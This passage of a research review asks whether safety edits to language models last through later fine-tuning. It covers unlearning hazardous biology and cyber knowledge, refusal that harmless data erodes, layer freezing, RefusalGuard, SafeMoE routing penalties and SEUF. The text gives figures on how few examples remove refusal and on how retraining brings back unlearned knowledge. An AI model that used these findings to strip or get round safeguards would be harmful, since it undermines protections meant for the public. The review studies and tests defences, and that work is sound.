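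Their unlearning method, forget-retain pruning, sets a small share of MLP weights to zero, choosing those with high *F* and low *R*. On the cyber questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 42.9% after pruning and 41.7% after further training on harmless data. With RMU, the score rose from 47.9% to 55.2% under the same training. The effect of pruning lasted, but pruning hadn't removed much of the knowledge, since 42% is far above guessing. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points, nearly as much as the 15-point drop on the cyber questions.

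One of the detailed results goes against the predictor. Gradient ascent with a retain set lowered the same model's cyber score to 24.5%, and the further training raised it only to 27.5%. Yet the unlearned model had one of the lowest gap scores. Chen and colleagues mark it as degenerate and leave it out of their ranking, although it kept more of its general ability than the pruned model did, with an MMLU score of 72.6% right after unlearning.

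The argument also does not cover training on hazardous text, as they acknowledge. Such text activates the inputs that harmless text leaves silent, so training on it can change the pruned weights again. They tested this on TOFU, but on WMDP they used only harmless data.

### Suppressed or deleted?

There is strong evidence that the unlearning methods of 2024 suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Retraining models on some of the forgotten facts restored others that the retraining data couldn't have taught. Shankar and colleagues also mention that words from the forgotten material can act as triggers, making unlearned models give worse answers to harmless questions that contain them. A model that had never learned the material shouldn't do this.

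The newer results are harder to interpret because a biology score of 26.4% after retraining could reflect either deletion or very slow recovery. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, the recovered share approaches 100% along every component if training goes on long enough. They argue that in practice the gradients along minor components differ so much between examples that they cancel out, and the old values can't be rebuilt from related data. If so, an attacker would gain nothing by training longer, and the difference between deletion and slow recovery would matter much less. They support this with a theoretical argument rather than much longer training runs.

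The best baseline is a model that never learned the material. For TOFU, Chen and colleagues trained such a model by leaving out the authors that the other models had to forget. As training continued on both the forgotten and the retained material, they measured how easily each model could reproduce the missing answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Passes through the data | Never learned | Pruned | NPO | RMU |
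|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

Before the training, the pruned model was indistinguishable from the one that had never learned the answers. After ten passes it was far ahead of that model, so pruning must have left something that made relearning easier. The other methods left more, and RMU left the most, although it had looked the most thorough at the start. *BLADE* (2026), a more recent unlearning method, also did well on TOFU at first but did worse after retraining on the forgotten answers.

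The models had learned these facts in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that kind easier to remove. For hazardous biology, the equivalent baseline would be a model trained from the start on filtered text. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Tian and Zhou compared their unlearned models with one.

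## Does refusal survive further training, and does protecting its location help?

Qi and colleagues first reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against its caution. To repair the refusals, a developer would need to know whether the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If it can, only the step from recognising harm to refusing needs repair. Otherwise, the model has to learn the difference again.

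### Which harmless data weakens refusal

Cao and colleagues examined 138 models produced by training on five harmless datasets, with 1,600 examples per run and three random seeds for each combination. In the seven chat models that are not mixtures of experts, LoRA training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs. Training on Dolly, a similar set, weakened it in 18 of 21 runs, and training on Code-Alpaca, which contains programming instructions, weakened it in 15. Medical exam questions never weakened refusal, and maths word problems weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B.

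Harmful compliance also varied with the random seed, by up to 26 percentage points between runs that trained the same model on the same data. A developer who tests one fine-tuned version therefore has only a rough idea of how the next will behave.

### The same probe at two tokens

In a chat model, a few template tokens follow the user's request and mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens. Cao and colleagues compared their probes' readings at that token with those at the last token of the request. They reused the original model's probes after fine-tuning to test whether the original way of encoding information about harm still worked. New probes might have found that information even if fine-tuning had rearranged it.

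They measured how far apart the probe's scores were for the two kinds of request:

separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) ÷ spread of the scores

The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained after fine-tuning. As a control, the last row uses a probe for whether a request is long or short, which is unrelated to harm.

| Probe and position | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
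|---|---|---|
| Harm, last token of the request | 103% | 101% |
| Harm, last template token | 38% | 87% |
| Length, last template token | 58% | 72% |

Fine-tuning disturbs the last template token in general, as the length probe shows, but the harm probe's scores there follow refusal much more closely than the length probe's do. Where refusal had weakened, the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests fell to 53% of its original size, and the spread grew by 30%. Together, these changes left about 41% of the original separation, close to the median in the table. Only the scores for harmful requests had moved. With the original threshold, the harm probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, but at most 3% at the end of the request.

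The rise in compliance had almost no relation to how strongly the models separated harmful from harmless requests at the request itself (a rank correlation of 0.16). At the last template token, just before the response, the correlation was −0.87. If the models had lost the ability to recognize harm, separation at the request should have fallen, especially in the models that complied most. The models therefore still represented the distinction when they finished reading the request, but lost part of it by the last template token.

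The same pattern appeared among requests to a single model. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median position of 0.39 at the last template token, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request, the ones it answered were still at 0.95. The original model's scores barely predicted which requests the fine-tuned model would answer, so these weren't simply borderline cases.

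The shift also came early. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, half of the separation at the last template token had disappeared after 25 of the 200 training steps, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. We would expect this order if the shift caused the loss of refusal, but Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the activations and make no causal claim.

### How much recognition is there to lose?

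The nearly perfect probe readings at the request are partly due to the test material, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other collections, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and models with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the request and 46% at the last template token. Separation still held up better at the request, but recognition was not completely intact.

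In the original models, the probe at the last template token flagged 97–99% of harmful requests from unfamiliar collections, but also 47–83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. The probe at the end of the request flagged 27–51% of the harmful requests and 1–6% of the harmless ones. The first probe seems to track the model's inclination to refuse, and the second the content of the request. A developer could use the second probe as a monitor that keeps working after fine-tuning, but at its original threshold it would miss roughly half to three quarters of harmful requests from unfamiliar collections.

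The surviving ability to recognize harmful prompts may have little to do with safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, 2026) compared three chat models with their base models, which had never learned to refuse. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.91–0.94 in the base models and 0.95–0.98 in the chat models, where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained reached about 0.84.

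Most of the ability to separate the prompts therefore comes from pretraining, and much of it may be recognising topics and vocabulary, so it is less surprising that this ability survives a short round of fine-tuning. For the same reason, a probe's success after fine-tuning is poor evidence that any safety training has survived.

### A routing failure in the last layers?

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this split between recognition and refusal. They propose that a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training only routes those representations to a refusal. In their account, harmless fine-tuning breaks that route but leaves the representations in place. (This routing is unrelated to the router in a mixture-of-experts model.)

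Fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely from 6% to 75%. Additional refusal training beforehand, on about 10,000 examples, lowered the starting rate to zero, but the rate still rose to 60% after fine-tuning. An earlier explanation was that the damage comes from the few harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful training. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples with the least resemblance. The unsafe rate still reached 53%, compared with 76% for random examples in the same test, so examples that resemble harmful training make the damage worse but are not necessary for it.

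LoRA delayed the damage. The unsafe rate was 2% after 100 examples and 45% after 5,000. Cao and colleagues used a different test and reported a similar range, 34–59%, for the same model after LoRA on 1,600 instruction examples.

To locate the broken part of the route, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusal was to changes in each block of weights. For a small change of size α in the most sensitive direction,

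loss of refusal ≈ ½λα²

where λ is the block's "sharpness". After fine-tuning, λ had risen 11.2-fold in the last layer's second MLP matrix, while the same measure for science questions had risen only 1.2-fold. In the middle layers, λ for refusal had fallen.

Guo and colleagues estimated λ from the gradients of the probability that the model gives to a refusal. Those gradients are tiny while the model is almost certain to refuse and grow once it is less certain. Sharpness could therefore rise because something else had already weakened refusal, rather than being the cause. This would not explain why only the last layers became sharper, so the location may still be informative.

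They also copied the last layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one, just before the answer. This removed 96.9% of the difference between the two models' preference for refusing over complying. But the last layer's output almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore refusal wherever in the model the damage was. Lee and colleagues use the same operation as an upper bound when comparing other layers.

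Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that the loss of refusal starts in earlier layers, though it may become complete in the last ones. Models that kept refusal and models that lost it began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and in five of the eight models the difference was visible by halfway. The two studies agree more closely on the type of component involved, since Cao and colleagues found the largest loss of separation in MLP outputs.

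The damage was easy to repair, wherever it was located. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals brought the unsafe rate back to zero. After training on 5,000, fifty were enough. Starting the answer with an apology also helped, without changing the weights. It lowered the unsafe rate from 60% to 2% in the Llama model with 10,000 examples of extra refusal training. These results suggest that the models still had much of what they needed to refuse. However, the general tests that Guo and colleagues ran after the repair, such as MMLU, do not measure whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests.

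### Freezing the layers where refusal recovers

If refusal depends on a specific part of the network, a company that fine-tunes models for its customers could protect refusal by freezing that part during training. Lee and colleagues tested this on six chat models from four families. They first trained the models on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which reduced refusal from over 90% to at most 6%.

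Lee and colleagues then ran each damaged model alongside its original on the same text. They replaced the damaged model's entire residual stream with the original's at one layer at a time, for the request and every token of the answer. Refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the state at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, while replacing it at layer 15 restored 77–91%. They define the recovery depth as the first tested layer that restores at least half as much refusal as the last layer does.

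Freezing the layers up to the recovery depth, which this result suggests protecting, did not preserve refusal. When Lee and colleagues froze them and repeated the same harmful training on the remaining layers, refusal was again almost zero, at most 3% in any run. The ranges in the table cover three runs per model.

| Model (number of layers) | Frozen layers | Recovery depth without freezing | Recovery depth with freezing | Unsafe answers without freezing | Unsafe answers with freezing |
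|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0–17 | 15 | 27–28 | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B (32) | 0–15 | 15 | 17 | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B (32) | 0–16 | 15–18 | 18 | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B (40) | 0–20 | 19 | 22–23 | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48) | 0–31 | 31 | 35–40 | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B (48) | 0–39 | 36–40 | 43 | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Recovery had to move above the frozen layers because those layers were identical in the original and damaged models, so copying their output changed nothing. It is more informative that refusal still failed, and how far recovery moved. In Llama, it moved at least ten layers beyond the frozen part. In several other models, it moved only two or three layers, which is about the spacing between the tested layers. In one of the three OLMo-2-7B runs, recovery occurred only at layer 18 even without freezing.

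A more detailed series on Llama supports the idea that the damage moves. Freezing only layers 0–5 left the recovery depth at 15, because training could still change the layers it had changed before. Freezing layers 0–23 raised the depth to 29 or 30.

The experiment with copied states shows that the damaged model's upper layers could still produce a refusal when they received an intact state from the lower layers. It doesn't show that those upper layers would withstand training aimed at them. To refuse, a model has to carry a signal from recognising the request to choosing the first word, and breaking any stage is enough to prevent the refusal. In earlier work on fact editing, Hase and colleagues similarly found that the layers identified by tracing were not reliably the best ones to edit.

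Lee and colleagues also tested a defence by Li and colleagues (2025), which freezes a band of middle "safety layers" located by another method. Li and colleagues had evaluated it on ordinary instruction data and data with hidden triggers. When Lee and colleagues used openly harmful data, refusal fell to 19% or less in all four models they tested, and freezing the published band worked no better than freezing an equally wide band elsewhere.

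Freezing every layer except the last helped preserve refusal in two of the six models. After further training, OLMo-2-7B still refused 66–73% of harmful requests and OLMo-2-13B refused 90–96%, while the other four models lost almost all refusal. All six are transformers with the same general design, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

### What freezing does achieve

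The near-zero refusal rates make the frozen models look less safe than they were. Lee and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't", and used a separate classifier to judge whether answers were unsafe. Freezing lowered the share of unsafe answers in all six models, most clearly in OLMo-2-13B. The position of the frozen layers mattered, because freezing the same number at the other end of the network had little effect.

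The two measures diverge because many answers were neither refusals nor unsafe. The share of such answers rose from 7% without freezing to 30% with it. Most were fluent, and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. In one typical answer, the model repeated a request to teach online harassment and then recommended being kind to others. These answers give the user nothing harmful, but a developer could hardly rely on them when most of the other answers were unsafe.

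Freezing was much more effective against small amounts of harmful data. A customer's fine-tuning dataset may include a few harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues simulated this with sets of 100 training examples, testing only Llama-3.1-8B.

| Harmful share of the data | Refusal without freezing | Refusal with layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal with the same number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
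| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At 5%, the model with frozen layers still learned the customer's task nearly as well as the unrestricted model. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave almost no protection, which is the best evidence that knowing where refusal is located can help protect it.

The 5% figure may not be a general limit because it meant five harmful examples in sets of 100. In Llama, freezing also preserved refusal after training on five or ten harmful examples alone, but failed with 25. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, 5% of a 10,000-example dataset, or 500 examples, would be far too many. With small amounts of purely harmful data, freezing kept refusal near its original level in OLMo-2-7B but only partly preserved it in Tulu and Qwen.

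### Protecting directions instead of layers

Freezing layers stops all learning in them, including learning that has nothing to do with safety. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect certain directions in the activations instead. They keep the model's weights fixed and train small modules that adjust its activations at selected layers. Before training, they find several directions linked to refusal, a small subspace rather than the single refusal direction. They then penalise adjustments that lie within it:

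loss = task loss + λ × mean ‖*P*δ‖²

Here δ is the adjustment to an activation, *P* keeps only the part of it within the refusal subspace, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (this is not Guo and colleagues' sharpness). Suppose the subspace is spanned by the direction (0.8, 0.6). An adjustment of (1, 0.5) moves the activation by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 along that direction, so it adds 1.21λ to the loss. An adjustment of (−0.6, 0.8) is at a right angle to that direction and adds nothing, so the model can use it freely to learn the task.

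The table shows the share of harmful requests from one test set (AdvBench) that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B after training. Accuracy is for the task in the training data, except in the first row, where it is for maths problems.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded: LoRA | RefusalGuard | Accuracy: LoRA | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 70.5% | 0.9% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
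| Maths problems | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

After the models were trained on ten harmful examples, RefusalGuard kept the success rate of harmful requests below 7% in all five models and on all three sets of requests. With two existing defences that also work on activations, the rates were 9–21% and 20–35%. When the training data was harmless, RefusalGuard lowered Llama's accuracy by about two points.

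The nine-point loss in the first row is harder to explain. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri attribute it to the limits on learning, but the model had no maths to learn from the ten harmful examples.

RefusalGuard and LoRA differ in training method as well as penalty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. A separate experiment that varied only the penalty's strength, λ, shows that the penalty provides most of the protection. Fine-tuning without a penalty raised the success rate from 7% to 41%, while fine-tuning with λ at 0.1 raised it only to 12%. Setting λ to 0.5 kept the rate at 7% but reduced usefulness by about three points.

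The benefit is less certain when the training data is harmless, because two studies disagree about how much damage such training does. Cao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on the same maths and medical datasets, and it then complied with only 0.3–1.4% of harmful requests, most of which came from AdvBench. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report attack success rates of 35–36% on AdvBench. Differences in the amount of training or in the scoring may explain the gap, but it is large enough that the advantage in the table might not carry over to another training recipe.

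Keeping the refusal directions in place may not be enough either. When Lee and colleagues added the original model's refusal direction back into damaged models, refusal in Llama recovered to 37% at best, compared with 92% originally. In Qwen2.5-14B it recovered to 98%, but the model then refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts. RefusalGuard could do better because it prevents damage instead of repairing it and covers several directions. But its penalty applies only at the layers where the modules act, and later layers could still turn an unpenalised adjustment into a change in refusal.

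Like freezing layers to protect edited facts, both defences help only a company that controls the training. Ten harmful examples are also a mild test, since Lee and colleagues' frozen layers also preserved refusal in Llama-3.1-8B at that number. Freezing failed at a hundred examples, and nobody has yet shown how RefusalGuard performs at that number.

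## Does the architecture decide how long a safety edit lasts?

How long an edit lasts varies widely even between models of the same general design. Cheng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning removed most of the edited facts in Llama-2 but few in GPT-J, although both are dense transformers. An effect of architecture would have to be distinguishable from differences of that size.

Mixture-of-experts models are a good place to look for an effect of architecture, because a safety edit can fail in them in a way it can't in a dense model. The router may stop sending tokens to the expert that carries the edit, even if that expert hasn't changed.

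### Safety routing drift

Two groups of researchers reported in 2025 that harmful requests consistently activate certain experts in chat models of this type, and that the models become much less safe without these experts, even though no weights have changed. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, asked whether fine-tuning can have a similar effect by changing the router's choices. They call the change "safety routing drift". For one harmful request and one layer, it is

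drift = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the original model's router gives to expert *i* at the last token of the request, and *q*ᵢ is the probability after fine-tuning. The drift is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

In an invented example with three experts, the original probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%. If fine-tuning changes them to 60%, 30% and 10%, the drift is 0.03. If it changes them to 20%, 70% and 10%, the drift is 0.63, and a router that picks one expert per token now picks a different one. The router's choice can also change when the drift is very small. If two experts at 45% and 44% swap probabilities, the drift is only about 0.0002.

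Kim and colleagues tracked three models during training on 5,500 harmless instructions, and again during training on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift rose in both cases, but more with the harmful examples. It also correlated strongly with the share of harmful requests the models answered unsafely. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because both numbers grow during training, as would almost anything else that fine-tuning changes.

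Their defence, SafeMoE, is a better test because it directly limits the drift. It records the original router's probabilities for 100 harmful requests and penalises the model for departing from them, with the penalty averaged over requests and layers. Before comparing the probabilities, it divides the router's scores by a temperature τ. A low τ exaggerates the differences between experts, so the penalty mostly protects the highest-ranked ones. By default, the correction runs once per pass through the training data and adds about 2% to the training time.

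The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely. The first three models trained on the mixture of summaries and harmful examples, and the other five on 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% |
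| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

On the first three models, the best of four defences designed for dense models left 13%, 11% and 25% of answers unsafe. SafeMoE's worst result was on OLMoE, where 17% of answers were still unsafe when the task was writing database queries. The models learned their new tasks about as well with the penalty as without it. Kim and colleagues didn't report whether the models also began to refuse more harmless requests.

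### Did the routing cause the unsafe answers?

In all eight models, Kim and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on the attention weights only. The routing drifted even though the experts and routers stayed frozen. A router computes its scores from the token's current state, so a change in attention can alter its choices even when its own weights stay the same.

Measurements by Cao and colleagues suggest how routing could drift even while a model still recognises harm. In their mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they looked at the fine-tuned versions that had become less likely to refuse. At the last token of a request, the state had typically moved by about half the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request. The probe for harm separated the two groups as well as before, because the movement hadn't brought them closer together along the direction it reads. A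 router reads other directions too. (They didn't measure routing, so this is only a possible link.)

The frozen routers also make SafeMoE's success harder to interpret. With LoRA on attention, training can satisfy the penalty only by keeping the states that reach the routers close to the original ones. OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer, so for harmful requests the penalty holds 64 different weighted sums of the state roughly in place at every layer. This might preserve refusal even if the choice of experts didn't matter. RefusalGuard protects refusal in dense models, which have no routers, by holding some directions in place.

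Full fine-tuning raised OLMoE's unsafe answers to 58%, and SafeMoE brought them down to 2% even though the experts themselves were free to change. Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation that routing is central. But the penalty still acts on everything that feeds into a router, so this result doesn't establish that either.

A cleaner test would force the fine-tuned model to route every token to the same experts, with the same weightings, as the original model. Suppose the original model answers 2% of harmful requests unsafely and the fine-tuned one 60%. If the fine-tuned model with the original routing answers 15% unsafely, restoring the routing has removed 45 of the 58 added points. If it still answers 55% unsafely, the routing drift was mostly a by-product of fine-tuning. Forcing the new routing on the original model would show whether the drift alone is enough to cause the unsafe answers.

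### Unlearning in one expert

Routing can also make knowledge harder to remove. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied four unlearning methods to two mixtures of experts and two dense models. The mixtures of experts usually lost more general ability and less hazardous knowledge than the dense models. During gradient ascent, the routers gradually began sending the hazardous text to different experts. This happened even when the routers were frozen, because changes in one layer alter the input to the next.

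Zhuang and colleagues call this a shortcut. The unlearning objective improves because the text no longer reaches the experts that hold the knowledge. Those experts remain largely unedited, while the training damages others that had little to do with the subject. If this account is right, later training could reverse some of the apparent forgetting by moving the routing back, without the model having to relearn the knowledge.

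SEUF tries to prevent this in two ways. It first averages the weight that the router gives each expert over a sample of at least 100,000 tokens of hazardous text, and selects the expert with the highest average in the whole model. Only this expert and its part of the router are trained. It then adds an "anchor" term to the loss:

anchor loss = ‖*g* − *a*‖²

Here *g* lists the router's weights for all the experts in that layer, and *a* is 1 for the selected expert and 0 for the others. The term keeps the router sending the hazardous text to the expert being edited.

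The results below are for RMU on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Ordinary RMU changed all the experts in three layers.

| Model and edit | Cyber questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, original | 41.9% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4% | 53.5% |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary RMU | 25.3% | 45.4% |
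| RMU with SEUF | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| RMU on a random expert | 27.2% | 51.8% |

SEUF preserved much of both models' general ability. Choosing the right expert clearly mattered in Qwen1.5-MoE. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, editing a random expert removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge than editing the chosen one, but lowered the MMLU score by a further 2.4 points. These are single runs, so small differences may be noise.

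The anchor contributed very little. When Zhuang and colleagues switched it off in a test on facts about famous people, forgetting was still complete and the MMLU score fell only from 54.9% to 54.4%. This makes sense because SEUF freezes all the earlier layers, so the selected expert's router receives the same input as before and is unlikely to drift. Most of the benefit seems to come from editing only 0.06% of the model's parameters.

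Ordinary unlearning does not always damage mixtures of experts heavily. Jin and colleagues applied RMU to the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and lowered its biology score by 39 points with no loss on MMLU.

Zhuang and colleagues tested SEUF against adversarial prompts, which recovered none of the unlearned knowledge, but they didn't test it against further training. An edit to one expert looks most vulnerable to further training. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 1,664 routed experts, and SEUF changes one of them. If fine-tuning led the router to stop choosing that expert, hazardous text would pass only through unedited experts. The anchor can't prevent this, because it applies only during unlearning.

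### One mixture of experts and three dense relatives

Cao and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, since the models they fine-tuned on harmless data included one mixture of experts and three dense models from the same Qwen3 family. Among the versions with weakened refusal, the mixture of experts complied with 11–22% of harmful requests and the dense models with 13–36%. These ranges overlap and the comparison has only one mixture of experts, so it isn't enough to show that splitting the MLPs into experts makes refusal last longer.

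The pattern is different for individual models. Each row below covers nine runs, three on each of the three instruction datasets. The nine for Qwen3-14B include two in which refusal fell too little to count as weakened.

| Model | Parameters | Compliance before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 3.1% | 26.4% | 23–34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10–36% |
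| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 2.1% | 16.3% | 13–22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 30.5 billion, of which 3.3 billion per token | 0.7% | 18.1% | 11–22% |

The mixture of experts did about as well as the dense model of similar total size. Most of its apparent advantage comes from including the 8-billion-parameter model in the comparison, so size alone could explain the advantage. But the mixture of experts uses only 3.3 billion parameters for each token. If that is the fairer measure of size, it did remarkably well, but the experiment didn't include a dense model that small.

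The models' safety training also differed. Qwen's developers trained the 32-billion-parameter model with examples and reinforcement learning, and trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter dense models to imitate larger ones. The mixture-of-experts model was a separately released instruction-tuned version. Since the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models both learned by imitation, that method can't explain why the larger of the two kept refusal better, but differences in training methods could still affect any comparison with the other two models.

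Cao and colleagues also trained only attention in their LoRA runs, as Kim and colleagues did, so the experts and routers, which distinguish the architecture, didn't change. The comparison therefore shows how refusal responds when attention changes around fixed experts, but not whether an edit stored in an expert is safer than one stored in an ordinary MLP. Testing that would require training the experts too, and Cao and colleagues didn't try full fine-tuning on the mixture of experts. In the dense models, full fine-tuning did far more damage than LoRA, raising Qwen3-8B's compliance to 41–71%.

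When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 500 harmful examples instead of the harmless data, again updating only its attention weights, its unsafe answers rose to 67%. The modest damage from harmless data therefore doesn't mean the model is robust in general.

### What else differs between models

Models with different architectures usually also differ in size, training data and safety training. They may split words into different tokens, which changes the router's input and the token position where a name or a request ends. The same fine-tuning recipe can change one model much more than another, or update the edited weights in only one of them.

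Removal of knowledge offers a useful check on how much these things matter, because Jin and colleagues ran RMU on two models with the same expert layout, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2. They also ran it on Gemma 4, which has fewer layers, half as many experts per layer, and an ordinary MLP that always runs beside them. All three then went through the same instruction training. The kept shares, calculated from their scores, are:

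| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13% | 56% |
| Intern-S2 | 3% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 | 36% | 63% |

Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, which have the same layout, differ by 23 percentage points on cybersecurity, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 differ by only 7. Someone who tested only Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 might have attributed the difference to Gemma's always-active MLP.

Gemma 4 does stand out on biology after RMU edits. But when Jin and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain set instead, its biology score went from 28.6% back up to 77.4%, close to its original 78.9%, and the kept share was only 3%. An explanation based on architecture would have to account for why the architecture protects RMU edits but not gradient ascent edits. Each method was also run only once per model, so it is hard to know how much of any gap would reappear in a second run.

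### State-space, hybrid and diffusion models

There is even less to compare for other architectures. A short literature search, which didn't look for hybrids separately, found no test of whether safety edits survive further training in state-space or diffusion language models. Researchers have edited facts in Mamba and in masked diffusion models, and have weakened and strengthened refusal in Falcon-Mamba, but they didn't train the models further before measuring the effects.

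The nearest evidence comes from image generators. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that concepts developers had suppressed in text-to-image diffusion models re-emerged after fine-tuning, so diffusion alone doesn't make a safety edit permanent. But image generators store and produce something very different from text, so these results are weak evidence of how quickly a language model would recover a laboratory procedure.

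A fair test on these architectures also needs careful design. The common method of training LoRA on attention layers has no exact counterpart in Mamba, which has no attention layers. In masked diffusion models, fact edits often failed on longer answers even before any further training. An experimenter who tested short answers before fine-tuning and long ones afterwards would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had weakened the edit.

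### A controlled test

To isolate the architecture, an experimenter would need models that differ in little else. Training them all from scratch would be the most thorough way, but also very expensive. "Upcycling" is cheaper. It turns a finished dense model into a mixture of experts, typically by copying each MLP several times and adding a router, and Zhuang and colleagues list it as one of the two main ways in which developers build these models. The experiment could go as follows:

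1. Start from one dense model and make three versions. The first stays dense. The second becomes an ordinary mixture of experts. The third has the same experts, but a fixed rule assigns each token to them according to the word alone, so its routing can't drift.
2. Train all three on the same text in the same order, including a set of invented facts as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Train a parallel set of models without those facts.
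3. Give every model the same safety training. Then unlearn the invented facts, adjusting the strength until all three versions score equally well on general tests and equally badly on the facts.
4. Fine-tune the models on the same new data, once with all weights trainable and once with attention only. Compare them when they have made equal progress on the new task, since equal learning rates can mean very different amounts of change.
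5. Measure refusal and the kept share at regular intervals, and compare the speed of relearning with the models that never saw the facts.

The third version is needed because a mixture of experts differs from its dense counterpart in size as well as routing. If the two mixture-of-experts models lost their edits equally fast, routing drift would not be the cause. If only the ordinary one lost them quickly, drift would be a weakness of the architecture, and penalties like SafeMoE's would address the right problem. A larger dense model would still be needed to separate the effect of having experts from that of having more parameters.

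Upcycled experts begin as identical copies and may never specialise as much as experts that developed separately, so a negative result might not apply to models trained from scratch. The same approach could work for diffusion models. For Dream, which began as Qwen2.5, the right comparison would be a Qwen2.5 trained further on the same additional text, but still predicting from left to right.

Researchers would also have to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B fifteen times, which provides a good deal of evidence about that model, but it is only one example of a mixture of experts.

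## Can a model be trained so that harmful knowledge sits in removable parts?

The edits discussed so far start from a finished model, in which the same weights serve both harmful and ordinary knowledge. During training, a developer can instead leave the harmful material out of the data, or let the model learn it in a part that the developer can delete afterwards. Leaving it out is the standard for judging the second approach, because a model can't recover something it never learned.

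### Leaving the material out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on such text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added to finished models did. By contrast, fifty passages were enough to undo RMU in Tian and Zhou's tests. Filtering did not harm the models' unrelated abilities.

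Filtering has weaknesses too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so a search tool might supply part of what they lacked. The model also learns from any harmful documents that the filter misses. Each training run produces only one model, so a developer who also wants a version for vetted virologists has to pay for a second run.

### Cyberattack data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

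Filtering achieves less when harmful knowledge overlaps with a skill the developer wants to keep. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and has since released its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

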